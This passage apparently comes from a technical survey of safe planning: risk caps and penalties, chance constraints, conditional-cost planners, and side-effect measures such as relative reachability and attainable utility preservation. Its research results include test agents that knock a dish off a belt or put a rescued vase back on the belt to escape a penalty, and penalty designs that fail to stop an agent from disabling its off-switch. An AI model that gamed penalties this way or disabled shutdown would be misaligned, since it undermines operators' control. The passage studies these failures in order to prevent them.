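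Raising the cap by 0.01 would let the robot take Direct in another 4% of runs, which adds 0.04 × 6 = 0.24 to the net value. That is a gain of 24 per unit of damage probability, and 24 is also the penalty at which Direct and Corridor tie. We can see why the two numbers match by taking the best score at several penalties D and adding back 0.10 × D, the most that a policy within the cap can lose to the penalty.

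| Penalty D | Best route | Best score | Score + 0.10 × D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Direct | 93 | 94 |
| 24 | Direct or Corridor | 88.8 | 91.2 |
| 100 | Corridor | 85 | 95 |
| 240 | Corridor or Outside | 78 | 102 |

Each number in the last column is an upper bound on the net value of any policy within the cap. The lowest is 91.2, which is exactly what the mixture achieves. At the penalty that gives this bound, the two routes and every mixture of them score the same. The cap is therefore needed to select the mixture with a damage probability of 0.10.

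*Solving Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Scalarisation* (Schmalz and Trevizan, 2025) presents CARL, an algorithm that uses this connection between caps and prices. CARL tries different prices for the limited costs and solves an ordinary SSP at each. When it has found the best prices, it combines the policies that tie for best at those prices. CARL solved 1,264 of 1,290 test problems, compared with 808 for i-dual and its successor.

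With a stricter cap of 0.03, the best single route is Yard, with a net value of 80. No penalty could make the planner choose Yard, but any cap on single routes from 0.02 to just below 0.05 does. The hospital that wanted one approved route with at most a 2% chance of damage can therefore get it by setting the cap at 0.02. Under the 0.03 cap, a planner that may mix routes would again do better, taking Corridor with probability 0.6 and Outside with probability 0.4, for a damage probability of 0.03 and a net value of 85.2. The marginal value of the cap is now 240, the penalty at which those two routes tie.

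A cap and a penalty also have different effects in a new building. When the corridor route cost 15 instead of 5, a robot with a penalty of 25 went back to Direct and broke something in 30% of its runs. With a cap of 0.10, the probability of damage stays at or below 10% whatever the routes cost. The penalty implied by the cap rises from 24 to about 57, and the best mixture consists of Direct and Yard.

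However, a cap does not penalize damage that stays within it. In that second building, Corridor and Yard both have a net value of 80, so a planner restricted to single routes may return either, even though Corridor breaks glass two and a half times as often. In the first building, the mixture of Direct and Corridor does twice the damage of Corridor alone and gains 1.2 points per delivery. Over 1,000 deliveries, it gains 1,200 points and breaks glass on 50 more runs. An owner who would set a penalty of more than 24 points per breakage would object, although the robot has kept to the cap.

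### Drawing lots over harm

A user may also object to drawing the route at random, because the mixture of Direct and Corridor has a 10% damage probability only before the draw. The draw picks Direct on one delivery in five, and the robot then sets out with a 30% chance of breaking something, even though a route with a 5% chance was available. A cap on the average could even allow a route that breaks glass every time, if the robot takes it on one run in ten and takes Outside on the rest.

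Replacing the draw with a schedule would not answer this objection. A robot that takes Direct on every fifth delivery causes the same average damage without any randomness. The objection's force depends on whether the cap is meant to limit total damage or to protect someone on each delivery. If one owner pays for all the glass and benefits from the deliveries, the yearly total matters, and the mixture gives the owner more benefit for the same number of breakages. If the harm is an injury to whoever is in the laboratory, that person gains nothing from the robot's care on the other four deliveries. The cap should then apply to every policy that the draw might select, which amounts to banning the riskier route.

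Randomised policies also have practical drawbacks. Trevizan and colleagues mention settings in which people need to understand and trust the policy, and teams of robots that would miscoordinate if each one chose its actions at random. *Vulcan* (2018), a planner for problems with capped risk, produces only deterministic policies because they are easier to interpret and repeat. Schmalz and Trevizan name aviation as a field that often needs deterministic policies for practical reasons.

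Banning randomisation lowers the delivery robot's net value by 1.2 points with a cap of 0.10 and by 5.2 points with a cap of 0.03. Finding the best deterministic policy is also NP-hard, so no known method solves every large instance in reasonable time, whereas the linear programme for randomised policies is tractable. Sometimes no deterministic policy satisfies all the limits. If the user wants a damage probability of at most 0.03 and a goal probability of at least 0.92, Direct and Corridor cause damage too often, and Yard and Outside reach the goal too rarely. Choosing Corridor with probability 0.6 and Outside with probability 0.4 meets both limits, with a damage probability of 0.03 and a goal probability of 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.90 = 0.93.

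### Whether it happens and how often it happens

The delivery robot's model records damage at most once per run, so the expected number of damaging events equals the probability of damage. In many problems the robot can enter a bad state repeatedly, and then the expected number and the probability differ. Suppose one policy breaks a single glass in 10% of runs, and a second breaks ten glasses in 2% of runs. The expected number of broken glasses per run is 0.1 for the first policy and 0.2 for the second. A limit of 0.15 on the expected number allows only the first policy, while a limit of 0.05 on the probability of any breakage allows only the second.

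A chance constraint is a limit of the latter kind. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *An Anytime Algorithm for Chance Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, developed a planner for such problems and applied it to routing aircraft. As Roche and colleagues describe the method, the user lists a set U of undesirable states and sets a risk limit Δ. The planner minimises the expected cost over H steps, subject to

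$$\Pr\left(S_t\in U \text{ for some } t\le H\right)\le\Delta$$

It quickly finds a cautious policy that meets the limit, then spends any remaining time looking for better ones.

To check the limit, the planner needs the probability that a run will enter U at some point from now on, called the execution risk. Alyassi and Khonji (2023), in *Dual Formulation for Chance Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path*, compute it from the end of the run backwards. If r(s) is the probability of failure in state *s* itself, then

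$$\mathrm{ER}(s)=r(s)+\left(1-r(s)\right)\sum_{s'}T(s,\pi(s),s')\,\mathrm{ER}(s')$$

The factor 1 − r(s) prevents double counting by including only the first failure in each run. Three steps with a 5% risk each have an execution risk of 1 − 0.95³ = 0.143, while the expected number of failures is 0.15. The probability of failure is never higher than the expected number of failures. A planner can therefore satisfy a chance constraint by limiting the expected number instead, as some earlier methods did, but it may then reject good policies that satisfy the chance constraint.

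If entering a bad state ends the run, the two limits are the same, and i-dual can handle a chance constraint as an ordinary cost limit. But ending the run is wrong for states the robot can pass through. In Hong and colleagues' formulation, costs stop accumulating once the robot enters a listed state. This is reasonable for an aircraft that crashes. But if a delivery robot breaks a glass with 20 units of travel left, those 20 units are left out of the plan's cost. This rewards plans that use up the whole risk allowance, preferably early in the run.

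Alyassi and Khonji avoid this by keeping two sets of expected visits. One covers every run to its end and is used to calculate the policy's value, while the other covers each run only up to its first failure and is used to calculate risk. Additional variables, each either 0 or 1, force the two sets to use the same action in each state. These variables also make the policy deterministic and turn the problem into an integer programme, which may take exponential time to solve exactly. For large problems, Alyassi and Khonji let the variables take fractional values, then round them at random until the policy meets all the limits.

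Even a correctly computed chance constraint does not count further damage after the first breakage, just like a single PDDL3 preference that covers all the glasses. A limit on the expected number of broken glasses would count each one. Alyassi and Khonji also consider a limit on totals, such as "in at most 1% of runs may the robot break more than three glasses". The planner then has to track the number broken so far. For quantities with many possible values, they round the totals to keep the problem manageable, so the plan may exceed the limit on the total by a small factor that the user chooses.

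The robot can satisfy a chance constraint on damage by staying in the storeroom and delivering nothing. But a minimum probability of reaching the goal can also be written as a chance constraint. *A Fully Polynomial Time Approximation Scheme for Constrained MDPs* (2022) does this by treating every state outside the goal as risky at the last step. Capping the probability of ending in a risky state at 0.05 then requires the robot to end at the goal with a probability of at least 0.95.

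### The cheapest successful runs

Roche and colleagues wanted a planner that would meet a minimum goal probability, P_th, without favouring the low-cost early failures described earlier. Their method minimises conditional cost, which leaves out failed runs, among all policies that meet this minimum. In their example, a firefighting drone that crashes after ten seconds has done nothing to put out the fire, and the operator cares how many drones arrive and how fast. If P_th is the highest achievable goal probability, the method chooses the same policies as S3P, which maximises goal probability first.

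Otsubo had already studied this problem in *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* (2024), along with a variant that also counts the costs of failed runs. His method approximates the probability of failure with a discounted sum that is never lower than the true probability, so the resulting policy always meets the user's limit. Roche and colleagues solve the problem exactly, if all costs are whole numbers and the robot has a fixed budget.

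Conditional cost is a ratio:

$$\frac{\text{expected cost, with failed runs counted as 0}}{\text{goal probability}}$$

As with GUBS, this makes the best action depend on the cost the robot has already accumulated. A run that has cost 50 so far adds at least 50 to the average if it reaches the goal and nothing if it fails, so risks are easier to justify on that run than on one that has cost 5.

Roche and colleagues prove that a policy without a record of past costs may be worse, using a robot with two ways to reach its goal. The patient method costs 5 per attempt, succeeds with probability 0.1 and otherwise leaves the robot where it was. The risky method costs 1, succeeds with probability 0.6 and otherwise leads to a dead end. Suppose the user asks for a goal probability of 0.64. The robot can make one patient attempt and then use the risky method, which succeeds with probability 0.1 + 0.9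 × 0.6 = 0.64. The conditional cost is

$$\frac{0.1\times 5+0.54\times 6}{0.64}\approx 5.8$$

A robot that doesn't track its costs must choose between the two methods with the same probabilities at every attempt. To reach 0.64, it has to choose the patient method with probability 0.53 each time, which gives a conditional cost of about 6.1. If it instead picked one method at random before starting and kept to it, the conditional cost would be about 8.7.

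The algorithm works as follows:

1. Pair every state with the amount spent so far, and count any run that exceeds the budget as a failure. Since the amount always rises, no pair can recur.
2. Guess the best conditional cost, λ, and set a bonus, μ, for reaching the goal.
3. Work backwards from the highest amounts to find the policy with the lowest expected score. An arrival at total cost C scores C − λ − μ, and a failure scores 0.
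4. Raise μ if the policy's goal probability is below P_th and lower it otherwise. Repeat step 3 until μ settles.
5. Replace λ with the conditional cost of the result and start again from step 2, until λ stops changing.

Step 4 may end with two policies, one with a goal probability above the threshold P_th and one below it. Before setting out, the robot then picks one at random, with odds that make the overall goal probability exactly P_th. It never needs to mix more than two policies.

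Roche and colleagues tested the method on nine Triangle Tireworld problems and seven versions of the river crossing, with 20 evenly spaced thresholds for each. Their baseline was the conditional cost of S3P. They also ran a constrained planner that minimised the cost of all runs plus a penalty for failure, trying four penalties at each threshold and keeping the best result. The table gives the reduction in conditional cost from the baseline for some of the problems.

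| Problem | S3P cost | Constrained planner, average reduction | New method, average reduction | New method, largest reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tireworld, 25 rows, flat probability 0.2 | 63.2 | 4% | 23% | 60% |
| Tireworld, 25 rows, flat probability 0.3 | 72.4 | 1% | 15% | 47% |
| Tireworld, 25 rows, flat probability 0.5 | 91.0 | 0% | 10% | 28% |
| Tireworld, 40 rows, flat probability 0.3 | 120.4 | 1% | 10% | 29% |
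| River, 35 × 35, current 0.1 | 79.0 | 40% | 47% | 56% |
| River, 35 × 35, current 0.2 | 101.0 | 39% | 50% | 61% |
| River, 35 × 35, current 0.4 | 101.0 | 0% | 23% | 45% |

The new method had the larger average reduction on all 16 problems and solved each in under 5 seconds, while the constrained planner took up to 51. In Roche and colleagues' own averages, the new method's lead on Tireworld shrinks from 19 percentage points at a flat-tyre probability of 0.2 to 10 points at 0.5, although they write that it grows as flat tyres become more likely.

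They acknowledge that neither competitor was designed to minimise conditional cost. The averages also give very low thresholds the same weight as high ones. On one Tireworld problem with a threshold of 0.02, the new method had a conditional cost of 28.4, compared with 39.8 for the constrained planner, but both policies failed in 98% of runs. The difference applies only to the 2% that reached the goal, so few users would care about it. The more useful result is that the goal probability stayed close to whatever threshold the user set, which a penalty can't ensure.

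### Abandoning the slow deliveries

Minimizing conditional cost tends to favor giving up, and a minimum goal probability only partly prevents this. Roche and colleagues don't discuss the problem, so the following example is an inference from their definition. Suppose every delivery can succeed, but half cost 10 and the other half cost 30 because of traffic. The robot learns which cost applies after incurring a cost of 2, and can then give up by waiting until its budget runs out.

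If the robot completes every delivery, the conditional cost is 20. If it abandons all the slow ones, the conditional cost is 10, and the goal probability falls to 0.5. Any threshold of 0.5 or below therefore makes the planner discard half of the parcels or more, although nothing prevented their delivery. For a threshold *p* between 0.5 and 1, the lowest conditional cost is

$$\frac{0.5\times 10+(p-0.5)\times 30}{p}=30-\frac{10}{p}$$

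This is 18.9 for a threshold of 0.9 and 17.5 for 0.8. The planner always abandons as many slow deliveries as the threshold allows. The scores in step 3 of the algorithm have the same effect. With a threshold of 0.5, λ settles at 10 and μ at 0, so a slow arrival scores 30 − 10 = 20, which is worse than the score of 0 for a failure.

Users who choose a threshold of 0.8 probably mean that they can tolerate failure in 20% of runs if the dangers of the route make failure hard to avoid. They are unlikely to want the robot to give up on deliveries it could certainly complete. A threshold of 1 would prevent this here, but it can't be met where some failures are unavoidable. Setting the highest achievable threshold in those cases brings back the strict priority for success that the method was meant to relax.

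Counting the costs of failed runs, as in Otsubo's variant, doesn't help either. If costs stop when the robot gives up, abandoning the slow deliveries still reduces the average cost over all runs from 20 to 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6. The planner needs a value for each delivery. If arrival is worth 100, which exceeds the additional cost of 28 to complete a slow delivery, a planner that maximised net value would complete every one.

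## Side effects that the goal never mentioned

A penalty or a cap protects only what someone has listed. If the user forgot to list the glassware, the delivery robot may choose a plan that breaks it, and nobody can list everything in a building that a robot might damage. In 2022, Klassen and colleagues proposed that a planner could work without such a list by comparing the world before and after a plan. Among the plans that reach the goal, it would choose the one that changes the least, or the one that leaves other agents most able to pursue their own goals.

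### Changed facts, blocked goals and blocked policies

The simplest of their three measures counts the facts outside the goal that a plan changes. In the laboratory problem from the first section, the plan that drives through the laboratory changes four such facts. *Robot-in-store*, *parcel-in-store* and *glass-intact* become false, and *robot-in-office* becomes true. *Carrying-parcel* doesn't count because it becomes true and then false again. The corridor plan changes only three facts because the glass stays intact. A planner that minimises changed facts therefore takes the corridor, even though the goal doesn't mention the glass.

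In *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Preliminary Report)*, Klassen and McIlraith call a side effect necessary if every plan that reaches the goal causes it. The three changes that both plans share are necessary, so only the glass affects the choice between them.

The count gives every fact the same weight, which can lead to bad choices. Suppose two chairs block the corridor, and moving each one changes two facts, its old position and its new one. The corridor plan now changes seven facts and the laboratory plan still changes four, so the planner breaks the glass to avoid moving the chairs. The user could give the glass more weight, but that requires the kind of list the method was meant to replace.

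The count also covers only the final state. Klassen and McIlraith give the example of a shopper who leaves the front door open for the whole trip and locks it on returning. To detect this, they define a variant that adds up the changes after every action, so a door that stays open longer counts for more.

The other two measures concern what other agents can still do. The robot carries out its plan first, and then another agent acts, as when roommates take turns cooking in a shared kitchen.

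- A plan has a *goal side effect* if an agent could have reached some goal from the initial state but has no way to reach it after the plan.
- A plan has a *policy side effect* if an agent's policy would have reached the goal from the initial state but no longer does so after the plan.

If someone moves the pans to another cupboard, the next cook can still make dinner, but not by following the usual routine. That is a policy side effect without a goal side effect. The reverse can't happen, because when a goal becomes unreachable, every policy for reaching it fails.

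To compare plans, the planner needs a set *H* of possible goals, each paired with the agent who might pursue it, and a weight *w* for each pair. The score of a plan is the total weight of the goals it blocks:

$$\text{score}(\pi)=\sum_{(G',i)\in H} w(G',i)\times\begin{cases}1 & \text{if agent } i \text{ can no longer reach } G'\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If each weight is the probability that agent *i* will act next and pursue G′, the plan with the lowest score is most likely to leave the next agent's goal reachable. The score for policies works the same way, with a policy in place of the agent.

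### Oil in the animals' way

Klassen and colleagues illustrate the measures with the Canadian wildlife domain. A robot truck has to cross a grid to a factory, and it leaves oil on every cell it touches, which animals then can't enter. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to wash its hands in a fountain. If the truck takes the direct route, its oil cuts the animals off from the tree, the wood and the fountain.

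The truck can clean up to three cells along the way. One plan cleans cells so that the beaver can still reach the tree and the raccoon can still reach the fountain. That plan blocks one goal, the wood, but it blocks two policies, because the raccoon also has to find a new route to the fountain. The truck would have to clean four cells to keep all three goals reachable.

### Turning side effects into costs

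Rewriting the problem lets an ordinary planner that minimises action costs find these plans. For changed facts, Klassen and colleagues use the soft-goal compilation of Keyder and Geffner, described earlier. Each soft goal is to keep one fact outside the goal at its initial value. Ordinary actions have zero cost, and after the action *end* the planner adds a cost of 1 for each of these facts that has changed.

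In the laboratory problem, the planner has to account for five facts. The total penalty equals the number of facts a plan changes, which is 4 for the laboratory plan and 3 for the corridor plan. Ordinary actions add no penalty, so the planner would accept a detour of a thousand steps to keep one more fact unchanged.

For policies, the compilation keeps an account for each policy in *H* instead of each fact. The user supplies each policy as a plan, and the compilation works backwards through it to find the states from which its remaining actions still reach the goal. If φ is the set of facts required after action *a*, and *a* deletes none of them, the facts required before it are

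$$(\varphi\setminus\mathrm{Add}(a))\cup\mathrm{Pre}(a)$$

Suppose a second robot intends to deliver the parcel by loading it, driving by corridor and unloading it. The conditions are as follows.

| Actions still to come | Facts required |
|---|---|
| None | parcel-delivered |
| Unload | robot-in-office, carrying-parcel |
| Drive by corridor, unload | robot-in-store, carrying-parcel |
| Load, drive by corridor, unload | robot-in-store, parcel-in-store |

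After *end*, the planner can avoid a penalty if all the facts in any one row are true. Otherwise, it incurs a penalty equal to the weight of that policy. The planner never has to plan for the second robot.

Goals require more work, because the planner has to find out whether the other agent can still reach them. Once the truck has reached the factory, a special action saves the truth value of every fact. The planner then either finds a way for the beaver to reach the tree or gives up on that goal, which adds the goal's weight to the plan's total penalty. In both cases, it restores the saved state and starts on the next goal. The complete plan with the lowest penalty therefore contains a plan for the truck and another for each goal that the truck has left reachable. Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues prove in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Technical Appendix)* that, for each compilation,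 the plans with the lowest penalty correspond to the plans with the lowest side-effect score.

### What the compilations achieved

Klassen and colleagues tested the compilations on 12 problems: the wildlife problem and adapted competition problems about aircraft, floor-painting robots and warehouse hoists. All weights were 1. The table shows half of the problems, with planning times in seconds. For the first two methods, it lists changed facts, blocked policies and blocked goals, in that order.

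| Problem | Standard planning | Fewest changed facts | Fewest blocked policies | Fewest blocked goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife | 17, 3, 3 (0.5 s) | 13, 3, 3 (20.2 s) | 1 policy (6.5 s) | 1 goal (38.0 s) |
| Aircraft (zeno-c) | 5, 3, 0 (0.4 s) | 3, 3, 0 (12.3 s) | 3 policies (7.9 s) | 0 goals (26.3 s) |
| Floortile-a | 6, 4, 0 (0.5 s) | 2, 3, 1 (16.9 s) | 0 policies (9.2 s) | 0 goals (56.4 s) |
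| Floortile-c | 5, 8, 1 (0.5 s) | 1, 5, 0 (18.5 s) | 1 policy (4.9 s) | 0 goals (97.2 s) |
| Storage-c | 14, 3, 2 (0.4 s) | 10, 3, 0 (7.0 s) | 3 policies (5.7 s) | 0 goals (16.2 s) |
| Storage-c3 | 14, 3, 2 (0.4 s) | 10, 3, 0 (163.5 s) | 3 policies (159.3 s) | 0 goals (53.7 s) |

In the wildlife problem, minimising changed facts lowered their number from 17 to 13 but didn't help the animals. An oily cell counts the same whether it lies in the animals' only passage or in a corner they never visit, so this approach gave no priority to cleaning the cells the animals needed. The goal-preserving plan blocked one goal, which is the best possible with three cleanings. The policy-preserving plan left two of the animals' three original routes open, so it also blocked at most one goal, and the planner found it in about a sixth of the time.

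In floortile-a, the plan that changed the fewest facts did worse than the standard plan on the goal measure. It changed 2 facts instead of 6 but blocked a goal that the standard plan left open. Klassen and colleagues don't explain this. One possible cause is that robots in this domain can't stand on painted tiles, so where a robot ends up can matter more to the others than how many facts it changed.

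The goal-preserving plans blocked no goals in 11 of the 12 problems, but standard planning already blocked none in seven. Two of the other five are copies of storage-c with irrelevant objects added, so the evidence that this method prevents blocked goals comes from three distinct problems. The evidence for the policy measure is broader, since it lowered the number of blocked policies in eight of the 12.

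All three methods took roughly ten times as long as standard planning or more, even excluding compilation time. Klassen and colleagues write that the goal-preserving compilation was the slowest to plan with, but it was the fastest in the two enlarged storage problems. It also ran on a different planner from the other two, so the differences in time can't be attributed to the compilations alone.

### How much the robot can still reach

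In these problems, every action has a certain outcome. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, developed a measure for environments with chance, where a program learns to maximise rewards. At each step, the agent receives its reward for the task minus a penalty:

$$r(s_t,a_t)-\beta\times d(s_{t+1};\,s'_{t+1})$$

Here s′ is a comparison state, called the baseline, *d* measures how far the current state deviates from it, and β sets how heavily the deviation is penalized.

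Their measure, relative reachability, counts lost possibilities. Let R(x; y) be the reachability of state *y* from state *x*, which is the highest probability of ever getting there. (A discounted version also gives less credit for states that take longer to reach.) If *S* is the set of all states, then

$$d_{RR}(s_t;s'_t)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\max\big(R(s'_t;s)-R(s_t;s),\,0\big)$$

The penalty is β times the average loss of reachability compared with the baseline. Suppose a robot can drive back and forth along a corridor between the store and the office, and a glass is either whole or broken. This model has four states. The robot can reach all four while the glass is whole, but only two once it is broken. The penalty is therefore 0.5β for breaking the glass and zero for using the corridor.

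A simpler measure would penalize the agent for making the baseline state unreachable. But the penalty is then 1 for any irreversible change, whether the agent breaks one vase or a hundred. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' tests, a box blocks the agent's way. Pushing it down wedges it permanently in a corner, while pushing it to the right takes slightly longer but leaves it movable. The agent can't restore the exact starting state in either case, so the simpler measure gave both pushes the same penalty, and the agent pushed the box into the corner. With relative reachability, it pushed the box to the right.

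The relative reachability penalty increases with the amount of damage, but each further bit of damage adds less. If the robot can break each of *n* glasses separately and has broken *k* of them, it can still reach a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of the states, so the penalty is β(1 − 2⁻ᵏ). The first broken glass adds 0.5β to the penalty, the second 0.25β and the tenth about 0.001β. A robot that has already broken nine glasses therefore has little reason to spare the tenth. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to states that people care about, perhaps by learning the weights from human feedback.

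### How well the robot could do other tasks

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, look at tasks instead of states. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions R₁, R₂ and so on, each of which stands for some other task. Let Q_i(s, a) be the highest discounted total of R_i that the agent could still collect after taking action *a* in state *s*, and let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. The agent then maximises

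$$R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i\left|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

The numerator is the change in the agent's ability to do the other tasks, compared with doing nothing. The denominator makes the penalty independent of the units. Suppose a robot that waits could still earn 8 by polishing a glass, 6 by recharging and 6 by fetching the mail. If it drives through the laboratory, these values become 0, 7 and 5. The changes add up to 8 + 1 + 1 = 10 and the denominator is 8 + 6 + 6 = 20, so the penalty is 0.5λ.

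The auxiliary tasks don't have to include the one the user cares about. Turner and colleagues drew 30 reward functions at random for each trial, and in their small grid worlds as few as five were enough. They argue that this works because the ability to do one task is usually linked to the ability to do others, so damage that harms one ability tends to harm many.

The designer still has to choose λ. In these tests, finishing the task ended the run and reduced every auxiliary value to zero, so the reward for finishing was 1 − λ. With λ above 1, the agent never finished. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent does something useful. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) instead adjusts λ during operation, with a statistical guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. This makes the penalty work something like a risk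 cap, although someone has to define which outcomes are undesirable.

### The choice of comparison state

Both measures depend on what the planner compares the world with. The obvious choice is the starting state, which works well if the agent is the only source of change, as the robot is in the problems of Klassen and colleagues. In other environments, comparing with the starting state gives the agent a reason to resist changes it didn't cause.

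Krakovna and colleagues show this with a sushi restaurant, where an agent has to walk to a goal square while a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. Once the customer has eaten, every state with an uneaten dish becomes unreachable. This counts as a loss compared with the starting state, so the agent is penalized. It can avoid the penalty by knocking the dish off the belt on its way, which takes no extra steps. Agents using relative reachability or attainable utility knocked the dish off when the starting state was the baseline.

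A second choice of baseline is the state the world would have been in if the agent had never acted. The customer would have eaten anyway, so the meal no longer counts as the agent's effect. But this baseline creates a different problem in another test. A belt carries a vase towards its end, where the vase will fall and break, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counts as a deviation, and the agent is penalized for it at every later step. The agent therefore collected its reward and put the vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting.

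The third choice, stepwise inaction, compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. Once the agent has saved the vase, doing nothing leaves it intact, so the agent has no further penalty to avoid. Turner and colleagues tested the different baselines on five tasks, in which the agent should

- reach a goal without wedging a crate in a corner
- reach a goal without bumping into a person
- leave its own off-switch working
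- rescue a vase without putting it back on the belt
- leave alone a pallet that is moving towards a person.

| Method | Tasks failed |
|---|---|
| No penalty | crate, person, off-switch |
| Attainable utility, starting state | off-switch, pallet |
| Attainable utility, no action from the start | vase |
| Attainable utility, stepwise inaction | none |
| Attainable utility, stepwise inaction, only losses penalised | off-switch |
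| Relative reachability, no action from the start | off-switch, vase |

Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would also pass all five tests if it used a stepwise inaction baseline and penalized gains as well as losses. If they are right, the difference in results comes from these two design choices, not from measuring tasks instead of states.

Some methods penalise an agent for gaining abilities as well as for losing them. A penalty for losses alone doesn't discourage an agent that is about to be shut down from disabling its off-switch, because disabling it increases what the agent can do. However, Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising gains can also discourage improvements that people would welcome.

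Stepwise inaction can underestimate delayed effects. Suppose the agent will be shut down after two steps unless it disables the switch, and its only auxiliary task earns 1 for every step the agent stays on. With a discount factor of 0.996, disabling the switch at once is worth 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250. Waiting one step is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch at the next step. The penalty is therefore based on a difference of 1, although the action's real effect is worth 250. Both groups fix this by simulating several more steps of inaction after each option before comparing them. The same fix is needed when the agent places a vase on a belt and the vase breaks two steps later.

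Doing nothing can also be a poor baseline. Krakovna and colleagues describe a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. Compared with a crash, spilling coffee in the car doesn't count as a side effect. Following the road would be a better baseline, but it is hard to define without knowing the task. In *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the designer specifies a reference action or takes one from an existing policy, and the method subtracts a penalty for harm relative to that action. In medicine, for example, a less invasive treatment could serve as the reference for surgery.

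### Whose options the planner protects

Relative reachability and attainable utility measure what the robot itself can still do. Klassen and colleagues criticize this because a tall robot can put an object on a high shelf without limiting its own options, although shorter agents can no longer use it. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) makes the same point about attainable utility preservation.

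The four-route example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that a broken glass costs the robot half of the states it could otherwise reach, and that a flat battery costs it almost all of them. If the planner applies the penalty once per run and damage is independent of arrival, the scores are

| Route | Expected loss of reachability | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.167 | 96 − 0.167β |
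| Corridor | 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.074 | 90 − 0.074β |
| Yard | 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.109 | 80 − 0.109β |
| Outside | 0.10 | 78 − 0.100β |

The planner takes Direct if β is below about 64 and Corridor otherwise. It never takes Outside, the only route that never breaks anything, because a flat battery counts twice as much as a broken glass. If the planner measured the glass owner's options instead, a flat battery would add no penalty and Outside would have the lowest penalty.

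### Effects on what others know

A robot can also harm people by changing what they know or believe. Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2023), in *Epistemic Side Effects*, give the example of eating the cake in the fridge while someone else still expects to have it after dinner. To take such effects into account, they give the robot a bonus at the end of its task:

$$\alpha\times\mathbb{E}_V\left[V(h,s)\right]$$

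V(h, s) is the total reward that a person can expect from state *s* after observing *h*, averaged over the different things the person might want. The observations matter because people act on their beliefs. Someone who thinks the dishes are in the right-hand cupboard will look there first, even if the dishes are somewhere else.

In the simulated kitchen used to test the bonus, a robot cooks a meal and a person comes in afterwards. The table shows how much reward the person loses.

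| Situation | Bonus based on what the person observes | Bonus as if the person observed everything | No bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person needs the dishes | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| The person needs the utensils | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The person needs the dishes and checks one cupboard only | 0 | 0 | never finishes |
| A sign warns of a wet floor | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| A cupboard contains expired food | 0 | 8 | 8 |

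In the first three situations, the robot with the full bonus put everything back where the person expected it, at an extra cost of 4 to itself. It also walked around the sign instead of knocking it over, and it closed the cupboard so that the person wouldn't find the food and eat it. In the last case, the harm would have come from a true belief, that the cupboard contained food. But the researchers wrote the possible human policies by hand, and the bonus counts a false belief only if it lowers the person's expected reward.

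Klassen, Muise and McIlraith, in *Towards Human-Aware AI via Planning with Epistemic Preferences*, bring beliefs into classical planning. They turn statements such as "Bob believes that the parcel is in the office" into ordinary facts and treat preferences about them as soft goals. A planner can generate these preferences automatically, for example by preferring that every agent have a correct belief about every fact. In the hardest version of a problem where eight agents exchange secrets, adding preferences for correct beliefs lengthened the plan from 7 actions to 32. The longer plan satisfied 60 of the 128 preferences, and at most 64 could be satisfied because nobody can correctly believe both a statement and its opposite. The results don't include how many preferences the 7-action plan satisfied, so they show that the method is feasible but not how much it improves beliefs.

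### What somebody still has to supply

The planner no longer needs a list of bad states, but the goal and policy measures need a list of goals that other agents might have. Klassen and colleagues wrote their list by hand, and they warn that a robot protecting the listed goals could do more harm to others. For example, the truck might use all its cleaning on the beaver and the raccoon and cut off a moose that nobody had listed. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, by Klassen, McIlraith and Muise, suggests learning the possible goals from data, and the kitchen study proposes inferring people's rewards from their behaviour. Planners can also ask people directly which effects are bad.

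The look-ahead is also short, because the goal measure checks each goal separately, immediately after the robot's plan. Suppose a robot leaves only enough flour for one cake. Either of two roommates could still bake a cake, so by this measure the plan blocks no goals, but once one of them has baked, the other can't. *Anticipatory Planning* (2023) addresses part of this problem by estimating the expected cost of the robot's own future tasks, though not other people's. In one of its examples, a robot that plans one task at a time moves a block out of the way into a region that the next task needs, and then has to move it again. The anticipatory planner puts the block elsewhere at a slightly higher initial cost.

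The compilations also don't cover agents that act at the same time. Two robots might each park a trolley in a corridor that one trolley wouldn't block but two would. *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* handles such cases with a supervising program that divides the penalty for a joint side effect among the agents, so that each can plan on its own.

The model's vocabulary is the hardest limit to overcome. If the model has no fact for a broken vase, the states before and after the vase breaks are identical, so no measure can count the breakage. Hand-written models often leave out such facts because the task doesn't need them. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise expect that models learned from data may have far larger vocabularies, which could include the vase even if the user never thought of it. They also call for new benchmarks, since the standard planning competitions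 are built on the assumption that the goal describes everything the user wants.

Larger vocabularies would make the planning harder, though. Storage-c3 is storage-c with enough irrelevant objects added to triple the number of objects other than the agents. Standard planning took 0.4 seconds on both problems, but the fewest-changes method's compilation time rose from 0.9 to 49.8 seconds and its planning time from 7.0 to 163.5 seconds.

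## Learning which effects are bad and how much to give up to avoid them

Comparing the world before and after a plan shows what the plan changes, but not whether people mind those changes. A planner can ask them, but their patience is limited, so it has to choose its questions carefully. Even with a complete list of harmful effects, it still needs an estimate of how much delay or expense the user would accept to avoid them.

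### Which questions are worth asking

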